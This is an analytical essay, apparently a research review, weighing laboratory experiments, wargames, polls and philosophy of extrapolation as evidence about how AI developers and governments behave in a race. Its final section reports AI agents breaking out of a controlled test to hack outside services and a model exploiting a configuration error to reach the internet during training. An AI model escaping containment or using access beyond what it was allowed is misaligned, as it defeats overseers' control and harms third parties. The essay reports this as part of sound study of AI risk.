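After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison of averages. (One figure caption in the preprint states the opposite, but the table of averages and the main text agree on this result.) The researchers collected the three groups' data on different dates, which weakens the comparison. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The groups no longer differ significantly once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

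The preprint's main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The clearest is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the two players were level, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

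The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The multiplier is about 2.3 in a simpler model and about 1.3 in the pre-registered type of analysis, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The second estimate has a *p*-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold for significance. Some of the association may therefore reflect differences between pairs. But the software matched people at random, so any similarity between partners probably came from reacting to each other.

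People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this link is only borderline significant in the fullest analysis. Together, the predictors explain little of why people switched between Safe and Unsafe from one round to the next.

### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. In the fullest analysis, players who are ahead choose Unsafe less often (*p* = 0.048), but the *p*-value rises to 0.113 when the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. In a simpler model, which assumes that a player's position has the same effect whatever happened in the last round, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often.

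Even the significant estimate covers only rounds in which both players had just chosen Safe. Combining the coefficients in the same analysis gives the estimates for the other cases:

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Odds of choosing Unsafe if one step behind, compared with level |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 34% higher |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Unsafe | Safe | 16% lower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 19% lower |

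Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so the last two rows probably describe more than half of all decisions. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit a narrower claim than the title's, that people who have been playing safe are more likely to stop when they are behind.

A player's position also depends on their character. To be ahead in this race, a player must have chosen Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders include many people who simply like Unsafe. This could hide a real tendency for people to relax once they are ahead, which counts in favor of the title's claim. Kassab and Xie's patent race largely avoids the problem because the experimenters varied the players' starting positions. A version of this experiment could do the same by giving one randomly chosen player a one-step head start.

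A more basic problem with the word "fear" is that a player who maximized expected points and had no feelings about rank would also choose Unsafe when hopelessly behind and Safe when comfortably ahead. Only players who win or tie can suffer the setback, so someone who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe in every remaining round without risk and gain an extra 1.4 points each time. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each extra Unsafe choice raises a sure winner's chance of a setback by 10 percentage points. On total earnings of about 110 points, that is an expected loss of about 11 points for a gain of 1.4.

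Players who are only slightly behind have a similar incentive. Suppose a player is half a step behind near the end of the race and has earned 12 points, which they keep if they lose. If one more Unsafe choice would bring a tie but carries a 50% chance of a setback, it is worth about 31 points on average. The gamble is attractive because the player has little to lose, like the hockey team that takes off its goalkeeper.

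*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, argues that this asymmetry makes Unsafe development a gamble. That is true only for a player who has a chance of winning or tying.

The rule is reasonable for some dangers. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model, assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which makes sense if the danger comes from deploying the most advanced system. But a company in third place can also suffer a security breach or release a harmful product, and the experiment leaves out these risks of cutting corners while behind.

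Existing data could help separate fear from incentive. When the maximum risk is 10%, a player who is certain to win loses about 1.2 points from an extra Unsafe choice but gains slightly more, so leaders have no reason to slow down. If incentives explain the pattern, the gap between leaders and laggards should be small in the 10% group and large in the 90% group. The published regressions don't test this, because they don't let the effect of position vary with the risk level. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants to explain their choices in writing, but the preprint presents none of the answers. A new experiment could apply the setback risk to both players. If players who were behind still chose Unsafe more often, the fear explanation would be much stronger.

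### Competition without a comparison

All participants had a rival and the same prize for beating them, so the experiment can't establish that competition made anyone less safe. Some people probably chose Unsafe because it paid more each round, or out of boredom or confusion. A group playing alone for the same prize and round earnings would show how many people choose Unsafe without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han list this missing comparison as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the figures for the rival's last choice and for position are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

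The harm in the experiment fell only on the player who took the risk. Much of the worry about an AI race concerns harm to everyone else, and the formal models disagree about how such harm affects behavior. People might be more careful when their choices could cost a stranger money, or they might care less about a loss that isn't their own. Fernández Domingos and Han say they chose private risk to isolate individual incentives, which is reasonable for a first experiment. But the 58% rate of Unsafe play is therefore weak evidence of how willing people are to endanger others.

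Their theoretical model adds less support than it appears to. Players in the model imitate strategies that earn more, and it reproduces the small differences between the risk groups. But imitation is very weak in the version that best fits the data. When two strategies differ by 10 points, a player who compares them picks the better one about 52% of the time. If all four strategies were equally common, players would choose Unsafe half the time, which isn't far from the observed 56% to 64%. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the weak imitation to noise in real behavior. The fit is consistent with people copying their rivals, but it would be hard to distinguish from that of a population that mostly ignores payoffs.

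The best support for their result comes from other experiments. They point out that strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, are common in long-running experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it would be surprising if people ignored a rival's Unsafe choices here. Taste for risk is usually a poor predictor in those experiments too. In earlier tournament experiments, people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the reward. That makes the title's claim plausible for contests where people can gamble with little effort, unlike those where catching up takes a lot of effort and players who fall behind get discouraged.

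If people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, monitoring and credible commitments might stop one company's shortcut from spreading, an implication the authors also draw. However, participants could see every choice their rival made, and nobody played a version with hidden choices. Visibility might help when a rival is careful and hurt when it is reckless. Copying also had a stronger effect than fear in the data, which suggests that a developer's relative position may matter less than what it has just seen a competitor do. That would fit the treaties that collapsed after one side cheated better than it fits some of the runner-up attacks in Intelligence Rising.

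### Other experiments with people

Few researchers have put people in a simulated AI race and paid them according to their choices. *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, Teesside University's page for the project behind the preprint, describes such experiments as new to the study of AI risks. The project began in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded Han's work. The researchers also plan to test how participants respond to regulation, which the published experiment left out, including rewards for good behavior and safety agreements.

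Most other human studies ask people for opinions. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment in a 2018 survey by a research group on AI governance. Its designers told all respondents that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or none:

- One argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a White House security official.
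- One warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

Respondents then rated two statements, one supporting more military investment in AI even if it made the race worse, and one supporting cooperation with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Only the article with the Musk quotation clearly changed the ratings, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Another experiment in the survey had 2,000 respondents, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. If this experiment also used all 2,000, each group had about 500 people.

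Since the Hawking article contained the same warning and had little effect, the result may depend on the wording or on who gave the warning. The study also made six comparisons (three articles and two statements). If none of the articles had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 26%. The more interesting finding may be that respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Many saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it, whereas in most models of an AI race, countries must choose between the two.

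In an experiment described in a forum post, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants read about a national security crisis involving AI in which no further intelligence would arrive in time and all their advisers recommended an immediate military strike. Of these readers, 38% authorized the strike. All the readers then estimated the chances of various events in the next 100 years. On average, they gave a 48% chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39% among people who hadn't read the story. The combined *p*-value for four such questions was 0.040.

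The story pushed readers toward attack, yet 62% refused. That is more restraint than one might expect from RAND's Cyber Surprise, although people answering an online question have no colleagues urging them to attack. The evidence that expected cooperation rose is weak, and those expectations are about what other governments will do, not what the respondents would do themselves.

Polls suggest that the effect of rivalry on public opinion depends on the subject. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, covered in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was building them. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant losing the lead to China. The firm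 had found a similar majority among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, when the tradeoff was making American companies less competitive. The researchers didn't randomly vary the competition, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers. But the polls show that people who hear about a rival don't automatically choose speed over safety.

### More than two companies

Several companies lead the AI race, and economic theory predicts that their number affects the risk of disaster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would on average make them worse off.

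Nobody seems to have tested this on people. Pham and colleagues extended the Safe and Unsafe game to between three and five companies, but with language models as the players. Across seven model versions, adding companies had no consistent effect, and the link between a company's rank and its Unsafe choices varied. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated what a choice was worth, so the researchers warn against treating their behavior as strategic or humanlike.

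That warning also raises the question of whether the human participants understood how the setback risk worked. They had up to five attempts to pass a comprehension test, and 27 people failed. But a person can understand that Unsafe choices add to the setback risk without working out that the risk vanishes for the loser, or what one more Unsafe choice costs a leader. Fernández Domingos and Han could ask future participants to estimate both before the race. If participants who chose Unsafe when behind knew that losing protected them, they would be responding to the rules. Their choices would be much better evidence for the fear of falling behind if they believed they were risking a setback.

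## When results carry over to real developers and governments

Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment competed for a prize worth £2, while the company boards they represent control billions. Players in the International Crisis Wargame acted as cabinets but had no real country at risk. Games and experiments are analogies, as historical precedents are. If someone sets aside the nuclear arms race because AI differs from nuclear weapons, the same objection seems to apply to these studies, which also differ greatly from the situations they represent.

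According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. Anyone who draws conclusions about a race among AI companies from a laboratory race is making this kind of argument. The three sources of evidence resemble an AI race in different respects.

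| | Nuclear arms race | Wargames about AI | Laboratory races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaders decide | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Mistakes cost lives or fortunes | Yes | No | No |
| The rivals compete over AI | No | Yes, as the designers imagine it | At most in outline |
| Researchers can repeat the situation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers can change one feature and compare | No | Yes, but nobody has yet done so | Yes |

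Pointing out that AI is different is therefore not enough to choose between them. Someone who thinks fear of a real catastrophe is what restrains leaders has good reason to use the Cuban missile crisis as evidence, despite its other faults.

### What an experiment can do that history can't

The strongest reply to the objection rests on the last row of the table. Historical causes are hard to separate because they occur together. When the United States built the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, it had a hostile rival, a war in Korea, a president whose opponents called him weak, and physicists who wanted to solve the problem. The program might have gone ahead without the rival, but there is no way to test that.

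Experimenters can remove one cause while keeping the others the same. In the International Crisis Wargame, some teams were randomly given a tool for hacking the enemy's nuclear command, and having it made them more willing to use nuclear weapons. Archival records could not have isolated that effect as cleanly.

The AI studies provide little evidence about causes. None of the AI wargames randomly assigned groups to different versions, so they are more like invented precedents than experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han found only an association between falling behind and unsafe choices. The experiments that best isolate a cause concern nuclear crises and cash prizes, so a sceptic who wants causal evidence has to rely mostly on studies that have nothing to do with AI.

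The reply also doesn't address the second half of the inference. An experiment can show that a cause affects its participants, but someone still has to argue that it affects people outside the experiment.

### Guala's answer, and a complaint about it

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, has written about this second step for more than 20 years. Guala (2002), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, argues against the view that the problem of carrying results out of the laboratory is unsolvable. Jones (2007), in *Against Applicability*, summarizes the position to attack it. On Guala's account, an economic experiment stands between a mathematical model and the world. It resembles its target in form, as a model does, but also in material, because its participants are real people who want money. The link to the world is still an analogy, and researchers have to support it with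 evidence from outside the laboratory.

Research on the winner's curse shows how laboratory results can be checked against real behavior. When several oil companies bid for the same field, the highest bidder is usually the one that most overestimated the oil, so it tends to lose money. Volunteers in experiments make this mistake. To find out whether oil companies do too, researchers need a side effect they can look for in both settings. When the seller publishes an independent estimate of the field's value, careful bidders should bid more on average, while bidders prone to the curse should bid less, because the estimate corrects the most optimistic of them. In 1986 John Kagel and Dan Levin found that publishing information lowered bids in their larger laboratory groups, and they argued that records of American offshore oil leases fitted the same pattern.

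Nobody has yet tested whether overbidding carries over to an AI race, though it is a robust result in lottery experiments. Mittone and Guala (2005), in *Experiments in Economics*, distinguish robustness from external validity. They point out that many experiments have no particular real-world target and instead add to a "library of robust phenomena" that people can apply case by case. Overbidding has persisted across thirty laboratory studies with different prizes and group sizes, which is a good reason to look for it among AI companies, but these studies can't replace evidence from the companies themselves.

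Jones thinks Guala asks too much. Cosmologists use results from particle accelerators to explain the early universe without first finding the same effects outside the accelerator. And if experimenters had to account for every factor that might matter, so would everyone else who does empirical work, including historians. In practice only a few factors are strong enough to need attention. Jones prefers Nancy Cartwright's idea that things have capacities, or tendencies to act in a certain way. A magnet keeps its capacity to attract iron even when something gets in between. An experiment removes interfering factors so that researchers can observe the capacity's effect.

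Jones is right that demanding a complete list of factors would rule out all evidence about the future, including the evidence sceptics prefer. But his own account doesn't help forecasters much. Even if rivalry has a capacity to make people careless, in an AI race it would act together with regulators, lawsuits, reputations and safety staff, which are too strong to ignore. Knowing about that capacity therefore isn't enough to predict whether people in an AI race would be careless.

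### Steel's circle

Checking the resemblance directly leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains how it arises. Two populations can differ in how much of a factor they have, how strongly it matters, or whether a causal link exists at all. For example, extra lessons might make schooling more effective in one town but less effective in another, where classmates look down on the pupils who attend them. Adjusting for the number of extra lessons would then make the forecast worse.

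Suppose an experiment finds that a rival's shortcut raises the chance that a volunteer takes one by 15 percentage points when the volunteer decides alone, but by only 9 points when two volunteers have to agree. If every AI company requires two people to sign off on a release, a forecaster might predict a 9-point increase for companies too. But a company's second signatory may be a finance director whose bonus depends on the launch date. To find out whether a second signature has the same effect in companies, the forecaster would have to observe how they react to rivals with one signature and with two. Those observations would already show how companies react to rivals, so the forecaster wouldn't need the experiment.

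Steel's solution is to compare the two populations only at the late stages of the mechanism, which every effect has to pass through. His example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People who had eaten it got more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could check whether a late chemical step in humans matched the animals' without tracing every step, since any important earlier difference would have shown up there.

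In an AI company, one such late stage is release preparation, which includes how long staff test a model, which faults they fix and who can stop the launch. Rivalry may affect hiring, investors and morale, but it can make a released model less safe only by changing something at this stage. A researcher with access to release records could study this stage without modeling the whole company.

Khosrowi thinks this works much better for explaining events than for predicting them. The aflatoxin researchers could study people who had already eaten the poison and people who already had cancer. A charity that plans to give out mosquito nets in a new region can't yet study how people there use the nets or what effects they have. People might use them for fishing, and the charity couldn't learn this from existing statistics.

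An AI race includes both kinds of case. Companies already compete to release models, so researchers can study past releases to see whether rivalry shortens testing, and experiments can help them separate rivalry from other causes. No company has yet faced the choice of whether to delay the release of radically transformative AI. The most striking result of Intelligence Rising is about that choice, for which Steel's method helps least.

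Khosrowi suggests asking the people concerned how they would behave. Villagers, for example, may know that they would use mosquito nets for fishing. Because people can misjudge themselves or have reasons to mislead, he recommends using several sources and asking people about others as well as themselves. A chief executive who says "we would slow down if our competitors did" has a lot to gain from being believed. Release managers who describe what happened the last time a competitor launched first would be better sources.

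*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) finds Steel's method similar in spirit to the older analogical approach, though more detailed, and suggests that some results may carry over even without tracing mechanisms. One promising route is to make the real situation resemble the experiment. Before the US government auctioned radio licences in 1994, economists tested possible rules in laboratories. The government then used rules they had tested, and the auction went as they expected. Diplomats could likewise test an inspection scheme for AI developers on volunteers and then adopt it. This would not work for an unregulated race, because nobody sets its rules.

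Reiss (2019), in *Against external validity*, argues that asking whether a result "carries over" encourages poor reasoning about the system people actually want to understand. Collins, in *Validity*, quotes a related point by Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, that a result may hold elsewhere in the sense that the cause still works, or in the stronger sense that the effect is also the same size, and that a study can be useful without either. An article from IGC, a research center on economic development, gives an example of an effect that varies in size. Women whose first two children are of the same sex are generally more likely to have a third, but across countries the effect ranged from slightly below zero to 0.15. It was larger where women had more education, so knowing how educated women are in a country helps predict the effect there.

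EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* lists the ways two cases can differ: "persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". For an AI race, the most important differences are in the people, their organizations, and the stakes and surroundings.

### Ordinary people and experienced leaders

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded to the treatments much more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Leaders and the public do hold different opinions on foreign policy, but Kertzer attributes much of that gap to differences such as leaders being better educated and more often male, rather than to their experience of the subject.

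Kertzer's findings are the best available support for assuming that an effect found in volunteers would have the same direction in officials. But the officials in these studies were also answering hypothetical questions, and they might respond like the public in a questionnaire and quite differently in office. Kertzer's elites also come from politics, so the comparison is more useful for governments than for AI companies.

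Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) put more weight on experience in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*. They conclude from the research that experienced decision makers often reason more strategically than the students used in most experiments, but can also be more overconfident. The two conclusions are compatible if leaders respond to the same pressures as everyone else but start from a different level.

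If mistakes cause much of the overbidding in contest experiments, experienced leaders should overbid less in an AI race, so the experiments exaggerate the waste. Overconfidence has the opposite effect when there are many competitors. Experiments probably overstate how easily leaders would reach agreements. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 American policy and business leaders play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The leaders turned down low offers more often than students and the general public did, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. Heads of government may therefore be harder to satisfy than volunteers who agree to spend almost nothing on a contest.

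Knowledge of AI is also different from experience in politics or business. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of their 43 games included some players who worked in AI or were training to, and say that this makes the stories more realistic. It does make the technology more realistic, but it does less for the players' choices, because someone who understands alignment research may never have had to tell investors that a product will be late.

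How leaders are selected probably matters more than any of this. The founders of leading AI companies are there because they expected AI to be enormously valuable and were willing to bet on it, so experiments on volunteers from the public are likely to understate how much these founders will race. The number of leaders matters too. Suppose 30% of people would release a system that carries a real risk of disaster. If five companies have leaders who are as cautious as the public and decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A race could therefore be dangerous even if most participants in an experiment were careful, because a single release could be enough to cause a disaster.

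### Stakes, scrutiny and surroundings

Steven Levitt and John List (2007) argue in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that people may look kinder in laboratories than they are. Volunteers know that a researcher is watching, the sums are small, the setting is artificial, and the people who sign up may be unusual. List had found that sports-card dealers rewarded generous buyers with better cards in laboratory-style trades, but were much less inclined to do so at a real market when buyers couldn't check the quality.

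Colin Camerer (2015) replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. He reanalyzed List's data and found the contrast weaker than it had seemed. He also argued that there was no replicated evidence that results failed to carry over when researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory to a field setting.

I find no reason in the evidence they discuss to treat laboratory behavior as worthless, and Camerer has the better argument. But his defense depends on matching the experiment closely to the field setting, which the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han does not attempt. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) covers field experiments as well as laboratory ones, including contests among employees, pupils and charity donors, none of whom could win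 by risking other people's lives.

Larger stakes should reduce some of the behavior that leads to overbidding. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the sum-splitting game in villages in northeast India. People often reject low offers when little money is involved, but they almost never did when the sum was worth months of wages. If volunteers overbid partly for the pleasure of beating someone, that pleasure should count for little next to a very large prize. Along with the declining value of money that Dickson points to, this is a reason to think that small stakes bias the prediction on spending upward.

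Real AI developers may be less cautious than the participants in these experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants read the maximum risk as a percentage before they played, but AI developers have no such number and must judge partly from what has happened so far. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who learn about a gamble by sampling it tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, while people who read the odds give them too much. If each release carries a 5% chance of disaster, a company has about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster (0.95¹⁰). Its managers may then conclude that critics who warned of the risk were wrong.

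It is harder to tell which way differences in scrutiny bias the results. If being watched makes volunteers behave better, a company working in secret will be more reckless than they are. But real companies face journalists, courts and employees who leak information, while a laboratory volunteer who chooses Unsafe remains anonymous. Experiments may therefore overstate how reckless developers are in their public releases and understate how reckless they are inside the company before a release.

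### Boards, investors and survival

In most experiments one person decides, but companies and governments decide through committees, budgets and chains of command. Pairs bid less than individuals in Sheremeta and Zhang's contest experiment, but the partners were strangers. A board is less likely to object to a founder who picks its directors or controls most of the votes.

Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2010) found in *Intergroup Conflict and Intragroup Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* that groups whose members each paid toward a common victory spent far more than individuals in the same contest, and more still when members could punish one another. An AI laboratory where colleagues resent anyone who goes home early somewhat resembles the version with punishment, as does a country that treats doubts about the race as disloyalty. Experiments on lone players probably understate how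 hard the sides will compete where competition depends on staff effort or national feeling.

Investors could be a stronger check, because a company that wastes money should eventually run out of it. Whether this removes overbidders depends on how investors judge companies. Suppose two companies compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, where each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If both spend the equilibrium amount of 25, each expects a profit of 25. If one raises its spending to 43, its expected profit falls to 20.2, but its rival's falls further, to 11.8. Investors who keep funding whichever company is doing better will therefore fund the overbidder. If companies always copied the more profitable of the two, spending would rise to 50 each, and neither would expect a profit.

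Investors who compare AI with the rest of the economy would see that both companies now earn less than before, and could move their money elsewhere. Competition for survival therefore reduces overbidding if investors are willing to leave the industry, but favors companies that overbid if investors only choose among the racers. Investors will probably choose only among the racers as long as many of them believe that AI will be the most valuable industry in the world. The overbidding rates measured in the laboratory would then be too low for the companies that remain. Managers also spend other people's money, which may make them bid more freely, as unearned budgets did in the laboratory.

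Governments don't go bankrupt when a rival beats them to a technology, so this kind of selection hardly affects them. They also face more internal opposition than companies do, which tends to slow them down. Wargames that let a team of three commit a country within half an hour leave out most of this opposition, so they are likely to exaggerate how quickly a government joins a race. Internal opposition can also delay a treaty.

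### How far one result should move a forecast

Nobody can safely test whether developers would delay releasing radically transformative AI. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter study hypotheses like this one, which people can't confirm directly for theoretical, practical or moral reasons. They use Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it according to how well that hypothesis would have predicted the evidence.

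Suppose someone is 60% confident, before hearing of Intelligence Rising, that developers would not delay. They then learn that no team delayed in the whole series. If developers really wouldn't delay, they think the chance of this result was 0.9. If developers would delay, they still give it 0.6, because the dice, the winning conditions and the approaching end of the session all push players to go ahead. Their new degree of belief is

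(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 69%.

The belief rises by nine points, but that result depends heavily on the 0.6. A critic who thinks the rules nearly always produce this ending might use 0.85 instead, which would raise the belief only from 60% to 61%. Someone impressed by the facilitators' explicit offer to wait might choose 0.3 and reach 82%. The two disagree about how much freedom the design gave the players, and running more games of the same design wouldn't settle that.

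The 43 games shared core rules and facilitators, and many of the players came from the same circles, so the games shouldn't each count as a fresh piece of evidence. If the rules push players to deploy, they do so in every session. The result was 1.5 times as likely if developers wouldn't delay as if they would (0.9 ÷ 0.6), but multiplying by 1.5 for each game would overstate the evidence, making it seem practically certain that developers wouldn't delay.

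For example, suppose that developers would in fact delay, but that there is a 60% chance the game's design makes players deploy regardless. If the design instead leaves players free, half the groups would delay. The probability that one game ends without a delay is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability that two games both do is 0.7. However many games the facilitators run, this probability never drops below 0.6, because every game uses the same design, which may mislead. If developers wouldn't delay, the probability stays at 0.9 for any number of games, because there is a one in ten chance that the players are so much more cautious than developers that somebody delays in the first game.

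| Games without a delay | Belief if the games share a design | Belief if each game were a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 69% |
| 2 | 66% | 77% |
| 5 | 69% | 92% |
| 43 | 69% | Over 99.99999% |

After about five games, additional games add almost nothing. Some real teams also didn't reach the last step, so the series contains fewer than 43 chances to delay.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for a related problem, estimating a percentage from observations that resemble one another. If the correlation between any two games is ρ, then *n* games give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 43 games are equivalent to about eight independent games, and with 0.5, to about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for Intelligence Rising.

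Sessions with different rules would be more informative than another 43 under the old ones. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of options for governing advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. If teams given those options still never delayed, the older rules would be a less convincing explanation for why earlier teams didn't delay.

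The starting figure of 60% also shouldn't already reflect these games. Someone who became a pessimist by reading accounts of them would count the same evidence twice by using them to become more pessimistic.

### When games and experiments agree

Getting the same result from two different methods can be stronger evidence than getting it twice from one method. *Artefacts in experimental economics* (Guala 2000) discusses a dispute about gambling. People often prefer a gamble with a likely small prize to one with an unlikely large prize, but ask for a higher price to sell the second. Critics suspected that the way experimenters asked for prices created this result. One response was to reproduce it with different techniques. If these techniques rely on different theories, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all of them to produce the same mistake.

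The condition about different theories is hard to meet for AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* came out of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where the first role-play behind Intelligence Rising also took place. Han co-wrote the race model in *To regulate or not*, and the volunteers in his experiment chose between safe and unsafe development, as the companies in the model do. The game and the experiment both contain a tempting shortcut partly because the same small group of theorists expected one.

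The games also share a link to nuclear strategy. RAND's "Day After" format began with nuclear proliferation, Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace scenario planning back to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at RAND, and players of all these games grew up with stories about the Cold War. Someone who refuses to reason from the nuclear arms race may therefore still rely on it indirectly, through the assumptions of the games' designers and players.

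Shared theory determines people's options but not necessarily their choices. The equilibrium in Fernández Domingos and Han's race predicted that people would switch to Safe at the highest risk, but they didn't. The economists who tested patent races and dollar auctions weren't thinking about AI, and few of their volunteers can have had a view on it. So when Aghion and colleagues' players invested more because they were level with a rival, this was fairly independent support for the company races in Intelligence Rising. RAND's exercises add less independent support, because their designers and players start from many of the same beliefs about AI.

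In the numerical example, a fully independent second result of the same strength would raise the belief from 69% to 77%, while one with the same flaw as the first would leave it at 69%. Most evidence on AI races falls between these two cases. On the question of a final delay, it is closer to the second, because no participant in any experiment has faced that choice.

The two methods also produce different results. Laboratory pairs who can talk usually agree to hold back, but teams in Intelligence Rising rarely did. Assumptions that both methods share can't easily explain this difference, so it more likely comes from how the two settings differ.

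## Game and laboratory predictions against events of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 leading AI developers had to decide whether to hold back a model, whether to match a rival's promise and whether to sign an agreement, much as players do in the games. Their decisions allow a rough comparison, although the games and experiments produced few predictions with dates or numbers.

### What counts as a match

A prediction from a game has two parts, a situation and what people do in it. It is a match if the situation arose and the real parties did what the players did, and a mismatch if the situation arose and they did something else. It is untested if the situation never arose or outsiders can't observe the behavior. Suppose the café owner's staff predict that the chain will cut prices when she starts serving lunch. If she never serves lunch, the prediction is untested, even if the chain cuts its prices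 that summer to clear old stock.

A game's prediction can match an event even if the game's explanation is wrong. A company's stated reasons help show why it acted, but companies choose which reasons to publish. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone who compares old games with recent news can pick the predictions that fit. The best protection is to list the failed and untestable predictions too.

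### Holding back for safety

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its final deployment over imminent safety concerns. People often pair this finding with the broader claim that a developer in a race won't stop for safety while its rivals keep going.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 seems to support the broader claim. In 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors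 are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited its rivals, but also complained that tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that politicians had come to favor competitiveness over safety rules. The company said it was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen. The event therefore matches a prediction about promises, since a company in a race declined to bind itself alone, but it isn't a case of a developer refusing to wait when it already had a dangerous model.

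Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in its July revision. The condition about the lead follows the same logic as Intelligence Rising, where a team should wait only if it is likely to be first next round too. Neither condition would apply in the situation people worry about most, when two companies are level and unsure of each other's safeguards.

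By August OpenAI had unilaterally paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In July its AI agents had broken out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for the pause.

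More pauses followed at OpenAI and elsewhere. In September an OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, which probably explains the timing.

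| What stopped | Reason given or reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs resumed after two weeks, and the largest planned run on August 28 |
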